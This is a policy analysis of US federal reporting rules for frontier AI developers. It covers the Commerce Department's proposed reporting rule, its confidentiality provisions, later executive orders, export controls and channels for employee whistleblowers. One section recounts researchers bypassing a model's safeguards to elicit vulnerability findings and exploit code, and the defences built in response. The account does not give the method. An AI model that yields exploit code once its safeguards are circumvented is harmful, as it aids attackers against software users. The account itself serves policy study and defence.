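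BIS's proposed rule defined training broadly enough to include both initial training and refinement through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. It did not specify whether a company had to add the operations from both stages together. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Each stage falls below the threshold, but together they exceed it.

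Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. A company would have had to give notice of any training run above the threshold, however harmless the model, but not of a smaller model, even one it knew could plan serious cyberattacks.

### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

A company with something to report would have emailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. Each notice had to cover reportable activities the company planned for the next six months. If on 15 April it planned to start a large run in September, it had to tell BIS then, about five months ahead.

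BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Once BIS pointed out that the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, but could have asked for more time.

This schedule suited officials who wanted to follow the industry's progress, but it was slow for an emergency. If the company with 120,000 chips decided on 20 April to start a 24-day run at once, it would owe no notice until 15 July, two months after the run had ended. Its detailed answers might not arrive until the middle of August or later. The proposed rule also did not require a company to file an incident report when someone stole a model's weights or a test revealed a new danger. BIS might have learned of either only through a later set of questions.

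After a company stopped large-scale work, the rule would still have required it to confirm by email that it had nothing to report for each of the next seven quarters. BIS could then have told whether the company had paused its work or just stopped reporting. A company that filed a notice on 15 April 2025 and then did nothing reportable would have sent confirmations from 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027. A new reportable run or cluster would have restarted the count.

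The proposed rule required BIS's questions to cover the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth: other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". In its explanation of the rule, BIS attributed all four to the order, but section 4.2(a) lists only the first three. The rule also said the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have asked a developer which contractors could access its weights. The engineer's manager would then have had to reveal the problem or lie about it.

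BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies involved. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one employee. If only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. Either figure is small for a company that can afford tens of thousands of AI chips. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, pointed out that companies that had answered the January survey had to report only what had changed since then, which would have saved them some time.

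### What BIS promised to keep confidential

A thief who obtained the companies' complete answers would have learned which models were worth stealing and how each company guarded them. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act addresses part of this danger. It bars officials from publishing or disclosing information obtained under section 705 if the president considers it confidential or the person who supplies it asks for confidential treatment. Officials may disclose such information only if the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. A person who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum penalties as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

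Section 702.3 of BIS's regulations extends the promise of confidentiality to everything submitted in response to a survey, whether or not the company asks for it. The Under Secretary who heads BIS holds the president's power to make exceptions. In its September notice, BIS confirmed that the same protection would cover all information submitted under the proposed rule.

The only stated exception to confidentiality is for national defence. It does not require an emergency, a court order or the company's consent. If a developer's answers revealed a flaw that also left its competitors' models open to theft, the Under Secretary could decide that keeping the flaw secret would harm the national defence, and then warn the competitors. He could not use the exception to release answers merely because the public would find them interesting.

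It is less clear how far BIS could share the information within the government, because neither section 705(d) nor section 702.3 mentions other agencies. Passing a report to the Department of Energy, for example, might or might not count as disclosing it. One clue is a paragraph that Congress added to section 705 in 1953 and repealed in 1992. It covered information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had administered price controls, and expressly barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department.

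The general clause arguably does not ban sharing with other agencies, since Congress wrote an explicit ban for one set of records. BIS's practice supports this reading, because it conducts many of its surveys at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. A careful official might still have wanted the Under Secretary's approval before sending a developer's answers to another agency, which could have delayed a warning.

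The promise also restricts only what the government may reveal, and does not expressly restrict how BIS may use the information. BIS enforces export controls, so a company might have worried that BIS would use its answers against it. BIS states on its website that survey answers will not affect whether an organisation can receive government funding, but it makes no similar promise there about enforcement.

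The confidentiality promise in section 702.3 covers answers to surveys, so it does not cover an unsolicited message from an employee like the engineer. She could ask for confidential treatment under section 705(d), but it is uncertain whether a message she chose to send would count as information "obtained under" the government's power to demand it. Neither provision bars an employer from retaliating against her.

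A legal duty of confidentiality would not stop a hacker, either. In September 2024, BIS acknowledged that the reports would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them. By then, it had held answers to the January survey for months.

### What developers and critics said

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, commented on the proposed rule. Bullock (2024) summarised their comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

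Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and handle the information securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. These requests addressed two features of the proposal that might reasonably have worried a developer, its open-ended questions and its lack of limits on how BIS could use the answers. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting as such. Both had already voluntarily committed to sharing similar information with governments, so the rule would have changed less for them than for a company that had not.

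The Americans for Prosperity Foundation did object to the principle. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute, which the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes with no direct connection to defence production. Republican officials and some technology lobby groups had raised similar objections soon after Biden signed the order. Some critics argued that the Act is meant to increase production, whereas safety rules restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency.

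Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak. Section 705 does not mention an emergency and ties the power to the administration of the Act, whose definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also regard safety testing as a normal part of making a sophisticated product, so information about tests is information about production. They cite as precedent a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

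In its notice, BIS connected every kind of information it wanted to the defence industry, perhaps with this dispute in mind. Officials needed to know how many companies were building advanced models in case the government had to encourage more development. They needed test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment. They needed security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on. Information about dangerous capabilities would help them prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models.

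Defenders of the proposed AI rule had more difficulty justifying its permanence. The rule had no end date, and BIS could change its questions as the technology changed. BIS had normally used section 705 for one-time surveys of a single industry that ended in a report, such as its 1994 study of the AI industry and the assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology that it completed in 2022. Even such limited surveys had critics. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data about industry would intrude on Americans who owned or worked in businesses.

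Bullock replies that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous. He quotes James Baker, a former federal judge who wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", although Baker also expected its use on AI companies to provoke controversy. Presidents of both parties have used other parts of the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The 2012 executive order also offers some support, because it directs agencies to assess the country's industrial and technological base "on an ongoing basis", in peacetime as well as in emergencies. An executive order cannot expand a power that Congress granted, but this one shows that the executive branch regarded such assessments as ongoing work long before anyone proposed applying them to frontier AI.

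The critics had a better argument based on section 705's own conditions. An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, which is difficult to reconcile with questions that "may not be limited to" any list. BIS could have answered that the thresholds defined who had to report and the notice explained why. It could also have narrowed the questions in the final rule, as OpenAI had asked, which would have made the rule easier to defend and kept regular reports. On the text alone, the defenders seem to have been right that BIS could demand this information, but its power to keep demanding any information it chose, indefinitely, was less certain.

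No court settled the matter. Bullock's view carries some weight because he did not defend every aspect of the policy. The July working paper, of which he was the lead author, had called this peacetime use of section 705 unusual and warned of possible executive overreach. He thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue, and in October 2024 none of the leading developers seemed inclined to. He expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

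## What became of federal reporting under President Trump

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. This ended the requirement that the Commerce Department ask frontier developers for reports. BIS had only proposed quarterly reports, so there were none to cancel. Developers had been required to give the government information because BIS sent them a mandatory survey, and after January 2025 nothing required BIS to send another.

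BIS must still keep confidential the answers it collected in 2024. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act and BIS's survey regulations impose that duty, and neither depended on Biden's order.

### The unfinished rule

BIS accepted comments on its proposed reporting rule until 11 October 2024 under docket BIS-2024-0047, according to its Federal Register notice. It never issued a final rule, and no known notice withdraws or replaces the proposal, so the proposal seems to have lapsed without formal action. This makes little difference to developers, because a proposed rule is not binding.

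The proposed amendment, published as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), could matter to a later administration because most of its text would still be usable. It cites the Defense Production Act, President Obama's 2012 executive order, and Biden's order as its authority, and only Biden's order has been revoked. It also defines "dual-use foundation model," so the term would keep its meaning without Biden's order.

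BIS would probably still have to ask for comments again. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the proposal as resting mainly on both Biden's order and the Act, and BIS would now have to justify it under the Act alone. A developer could also object that the 2024 comments are out of date because the industry has changed so much since.

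A president could get reports quickly without the rule. Obama's order already delegates the power to demand information, and BIS's existing regulations let it send a mandatory survey. BIS got a survey to developers in 2024, 88 days after Biden signed his 2023 order, and it could reuse some of that work for a new one. Even if Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2026, BIS could arguably send a survey until September 2028, because the power to obtain information outlasts the Act by two years.

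### Export controls on model weights

BIS could also learn about frontier models through export licences. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips, according to Steptoe. The control on weights applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Biden's reporting order used the same threshold.

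A developer that needed a licence to put such a model on a foreign server would have had to tell BIS about the transfer. The rule also capped exports of advanced chips to most countries outside a small circle of close allies. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how providers could get a higher cap by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. A country could also get a higher cap by reaching an understanding with the US government. Under these provisions, BIS would not have received a developer's test results or learned that a contractor in California could copy a model.

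The control could still have helped some employees. An engineer who found that her company was sending controlled weights abroad without a licence could have reported a violation of a federal rule, which section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code requires for whistleblower protection.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the replacement was on BIS's list of planned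 rules.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on 13 March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) notes that the agency's agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Freifeld also spoke to people who had seen the draft and found it burdensome, as Commerce had found Biden's rule.

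Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the control on weights in June 2026 as a licence requirement that BIS was not enforcing, whereas other lawyers write as if BIS had already repealed the whole rule. An employee who reported a breach would be relying on a rule that BIS had publicly disowned.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

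Trump issued his own policy on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to voluntarily provide access to their models before release, whereas Biden's order required them to submit written reports.

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which works in steps:

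- a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies;
- if it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- the developer and the government may then choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which could be well ahead of the public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model for three days would still be within the framework.

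| | Biden's order and BIS's proposed rule | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Set by computing power | Set by a classified test of cyber ability |
| What the government gets | Written answers about training, weights and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | Every quarter | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
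| Who decides or collects | BIS | NSA designates models; no single office named to receive them |
| Security of the weights | Developers had to describe it | No question about it |

Officials with access to a model can test it themselves instead of relying on its developer's summary of the results. Testing a model's abilities could also catch a dangerous model that used too little computing power to meet Biden's threshold. But the test covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, even though Biden's definition listed that danger first.

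The order provides for "the Federal Government" to have access to a model but does not say which office would hold it. It names the Commerce Department only as an agency to consult, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and does not mention BIS. A separate clearinghouse led by the Treasury will handle software flaws, which are different from flaws in how a developer protects its models. The order has no provision for an employee to contact the government.

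Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A reporting duty is different, because a company that has reported can go ahead without waiting for permission. The order therefore does not stop BIS from sending another survey under the Defense Production Act. It might, however, give developers a new argument against one, because section 705 of the Act forbids the government to demand information that an agency already has in adequate form. A developer whose model the NSA had just tested could say that the government already had its cyber test results. It could not make the same argument about how it protects the model's weights, because the framework does not cover that.

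In its July 2026 analysis, the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review period was too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, came closer to addressing the engineer's concern. It directs the secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include information sharing and joint testing. An official visiting a developer under the memorandum might well discover the contractor's access to the weights, but the official would be there at the company's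 invitation, and its managers would probably decide what to show.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

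The government acted on a report from outside Anthropic, Fable's developer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie writes that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Fortune (2026), the administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum, and the company responded with frantic calls to the White House. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same, but did not persuade the officials.

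On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

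Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, as Freifeld reported from a copy of the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

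The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were adequate for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the licence requirement for both models 18 days after it began. Anthropic restored access the next day.

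In between, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also found that every older and weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. That suggests the discovery was less alarming than the government's reaction implied, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale.

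### The legal power behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS's export regulations let the government use these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

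The letter cited a regulation on exports that might support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either applies. The first covers only some countries, while the letter applied to people from every country. Both also require an export, and it is hard to say what Anthropic exports when a person in France types a question and gets an answer from a server in the United States.

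For foreign nationals inside the country, Commerce had to rely on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to the foreigner's home country. But the regulations require a release of the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

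Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts with Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, who had tested the models, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

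The argument for Commerce is much stronger for the weights themselves, since whoever has them has the technology. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Suppose a contractor's foreign workers had been able to copy Fable's weights without a licence during those 18 days. An Anthropic employee who reported it could have cited a suspected breach of federal export rules, and section 1102.5 would probably have protected her. The same disclosure a month earlier or later might not have concerned any violation.

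### Whether BIS itself acted

The Commerce Secretary signed the letter, but BIS held the authority and administered the requirement. Anthropic had to submit any licence application through BIS's online portal, and the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Kessler treated the decision as his agency's own when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, unlike a licence decision, which the State, Defense and Energy departments can review.

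Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Kessler took part in those discussions. Neither account is conclusive, because Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and Kessler had reason to present the decision as orderly. In both accounts, however, BIS provided the legal means of acting on a warning but did not judge whether the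 warning was sound.

The episode also showed what can happen to a warning when no office is ready to receive it. The Amazon researchers' finding called for the sort of triage described earlier, to determine how serious the flaw was and whether other models could do the same. The House members were still asking about other models six days after the shutdown. An ordinary employee with a similar finding could not count on her chief executive to take it to the White House, and she might keep quiet if she thought a narrow flaw could lead the government to withdraw her employer's main product worldwide.

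Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first two. It might have scored higher on the third, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A common scale would not remove such disagreements, but officials and developers could have argued about the same four criteria.

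### Voluntary reports with a threat behind them

Anthropic also promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The promised reports go beyond BIS's proposed rule in one respect, because the rule had no provision for promptly reporting a newly discovered danger. But Anthropic decides what is significant, and its announcement does not name an office that will receive the reports. Its promise about jailbreaks and misuse does not mention theft of weights, and no other developer is required to make similar reports.

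The government can press developers to come forward. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a similar request, according to DW. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. A developer that stays outside the framework breaks no law, but it has seen how a private letter can affect a competitor. It is uncertain whether the threat would survive a serious court challenge, because the legal case for the letter is weak.

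### The accord, the Force and the new Congress

After a summer of hacking incidents involving AI agents, the White House turned to another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so it cannot create a duty to report. A worried engineer might also be able to take her concerns to the auditor or board committee, but neither is a government office, and the accord, unlike a statute, could not protect her from being fired.

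On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). There is no known public mandate to receive employees' disclosures. The appointment alone gave Clayton no power to demand reports from developers, which would require a statute such as the Defense Production Act. Only Congress could add federal protection for people who made disclosures to him.

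At the start of December 2026, federal requirements to report AI incidents were still only proposals from lawmakers and outside groups, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers a month earlier. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

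More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to call their own contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened.

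## The case for BIS as the receiver

In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI said that if the Trump administration kept Biden's reporting requirements in some form, the "natural choice" to receive disclosures would be the agency that collected and processed the companies' reports, which at the time was BIS.

The Institute nominated BIS because BIS collected the companies' reports. If the White House had given that work to another office, the Institute would have nominated that office. It did not argue that BIS had the best staff, the most secure computers or the most useful powers.

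That condition is no longer met, because no agency is known to collect what BIS collected in 2024. Taken literally, the Institute's argument therefore no longer supports choosing any agency as the receiver.

BIS still has the experience of one survey, but that experience depends on people and procedures that BIS has had little reason to maintain since January 2025. It has also lost the means of checking a disclosure. If developers still filed reports and the engineer told BIS that a contractor's workers could copy her employer's weights, an official could check whether the company's latest report on its security mentioned the contractor. Today the official would have only the answers from 2024, which might be older than both the contract and the model. To learn more, he would have to ask the company, which might expose the engineer.

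### The employee channel proposed in 2024

In October 2024 comments on the proposed reporting rule, two organisations asked BIS to combine company reports with employee disclosures.

Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. He argued that a company's own researchers are the most likely to find a dangerous capability first, and that they may fear reprisals if they raise it internally. The company might deliberately mislead BIS, or it might report in good faith but leave out a dissenting view, since experts can disagree about what a test result means. An anonymous channel would let BIS hear from the dissenters and get news between quarterly reports. Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, so that BIS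 would not have to wait for the next quarterly report.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, described how such a channel might work. Employees would write to a BIS mailbox if their company's reports were inaccurate or misleading, or if they knew of other risks to safety or national security. Each developer would have to confirm in its reports that it had told staff about the mailbox and that its nondisclosure agreements would not prohibit, punish or discourage using it. Officials would also interview employees from several teams every quarter, choosing them from a staff list.

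The interviews could have helped protect a worried employee. If BIS had spoken to a dozen people at her company each quarter, a later question about contractors would not have immediately identified her as the source. Her employer might still have found out who attended, and its lawyers might have prepared those employees for the interviews.

Palisade wanted the government to forbid retaliation against people who used the mailbox, but thought an anonymous mailbox would be valuable even without that protection. This fallback was realistic because the proposed rule rested on a power to gather information, which BIS probably could not have used to give employees a new right against dismissal.

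BIS could open such a mailbox without waiting for Congress. But it would have no current company reports to compare with the messages, and no power to make developers tell their staff about the mailbox unless it sent the developers another mandatory survey.

### What BIS has apart from the reports

The strongest case for BIS today rests on its main work, export control. The 2024 clearinghouse proposal named BIS as a possible home for the new office, partly because BIS had learned about AI and computer hardware by administering these controls. BIS is also in the same department as the government's AI testing centre, whose experts could assess disclosures that BIS staff could not.

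BIS has continued to build this knowledge. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, under which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, BIS has to understand how data centres share work, because separate sites count together if they operate as a single pool. This knowledge would help an official assess a report that a developer was secretly training a model for a Chinese customer, but it would help less with a report about passwords and permissions.

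BIS can also investigate. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, BIS had 247 funded positions in export enforcement in the 2024 fiscal year. These include special agents with law enforcement authority, and Congress has given BIS powers to search at the border and run undercover operations. Another BIS office, created in 2022, looks for threats from foreign adversaries in the information technology supply chain. These staff would be well suited to finding out whether the engineer's contractor had links to a foreign government, but the agents would need to suspect an export offence to use their powers, which come from export law.

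Companies have reason to take BIS seriously. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, and recent cases include a $252 million settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act also generally keeps licence applications and related information from the public, so BIS is used to holding technical details that companies would not want competitors to see. Congress can still release such records. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (November 2026) reported that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had used his authority to release licensing records showing that Commerce had approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in about six months. Those records concerned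 sales rather than anyone's identity, but their release shows that a company cannot count on permanent secrecy. It is also uncertain whether section 1761(h) would cover an employee's message about a danger unrelated to exports.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A bill before Congress would give BIS much of what a receiving agency needs, though only for violations of export controls. Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Mark Warner (D-VA) introduced the bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025 to discourage smuggling of American AI chips.

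Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, explains that BIS needs informants because neither it nor the exporting companies can fully see where chips end up or who ultimately owns them. In the largest known violation, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made enough chip dies for Huawei to produce more than a million AI accelerators. This came to light only after the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei chip appeared to have been made by TSMC. By the time TSMC reported the violation to the US authorities, millions of chips had reached China.

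The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would require Commerce to run a secure online portal for such reports and pay informants 10% to 30% of any fine it collected because of them. Two people who reported jointly would split the reward equally. Foreigners could also take part, which matters because much smuggling happens abroad. The bill as introduced limited rewards to cases with penalties above $1 million, according to an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports the bill. The version the Senate passed has no such minimum.

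Informants could stay anonymous and report through a lawyer, though Commerce could require a name before paying a reward. Officials could not reveal information likely to identify an informant unless the law required it, for example to the accused company in a public proceeding. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The informant would get an update at least every 90 days. An employee whose company punished her for reporting could sue in federal court for her job back, her legal costs and double her lost pay.

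Some of the people best placed to notice a violation might not receive a reward. The bill generally denies rewards for information that people obtained through certain compliance or internal audit roles. People in those roles could still qualify if they had told the company's compliance chief or their own supervisor at least 120 days earlier, or if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation.

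The money would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Grunewald, of IAPS, thought the fund could start before the programme had produced any penalties, because BIS already collected a median of about $13 million a year in penalties. But under the U.S. Senate text, only fines from cases that whistleblowers helped to start or prove go into the fund. Until the first of those fines arrives, BIS must pay for the programme, including the portal, the publicity and the staff who read the reports, from its existing budget.

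The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but no vote by the full House is known. The bill was not among the chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill; Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three others. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

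### Why it would miss most AI security disclosures

The Act would protect and reward people who report a "possible violation" of export control law. Some AI disclosures would qualify, but many of the most important ones would not.

| What an employee discovers | Would the Act cover a report to BIS? |
|---|---|
| A reseller is smuggling restricted chips to China | Yes |
| An exporter is knowingly supplying a data centre that rents too much computing power to Chinese companies, without a licence | Yes |
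| A developer is ignoring a licence requirement that BIS has imposed on its model by letter | Yes |
| A contractor's workers can copy a model's weights | Only if an export restriction might apply |
| Managers are hiding a test in which a model helped to design a biological weapon | No |

The engineer's report about the contractor became harder to fit under the Act in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the new chip rule formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule and removed its control on model weights. Until then, she could have argued that giving foreign workers access violated the control, even though it wasn't being enforced. She would now need to cite another restriction, such as the rule on exports that might support military intelligence in certain countries. If the contractor's workers were all Americans in California, she would probably have no export violation to report,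 even if one of them planned to sell the weights.

The word "possible" gives an informant a little leeway. She does not have to prove a violation, but the bill denies protection against retaliation to people who knowingly report false information. An employee who knows her report has nothing to do with exports could not rely on that wording.

Even a report that qualified might be handled too slowly. Sixty days is a reasonable time to decide whether a shipping record is credible, but it could be far too long for exposed weights, and the bill has no faster process for emergencies.

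Congress could extend the Act to AI security disclosures, which would give BIS a portal, rules on anonymity and trained staff to build on. But BIS would need another source of money, because a report of a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to pay into the fund.

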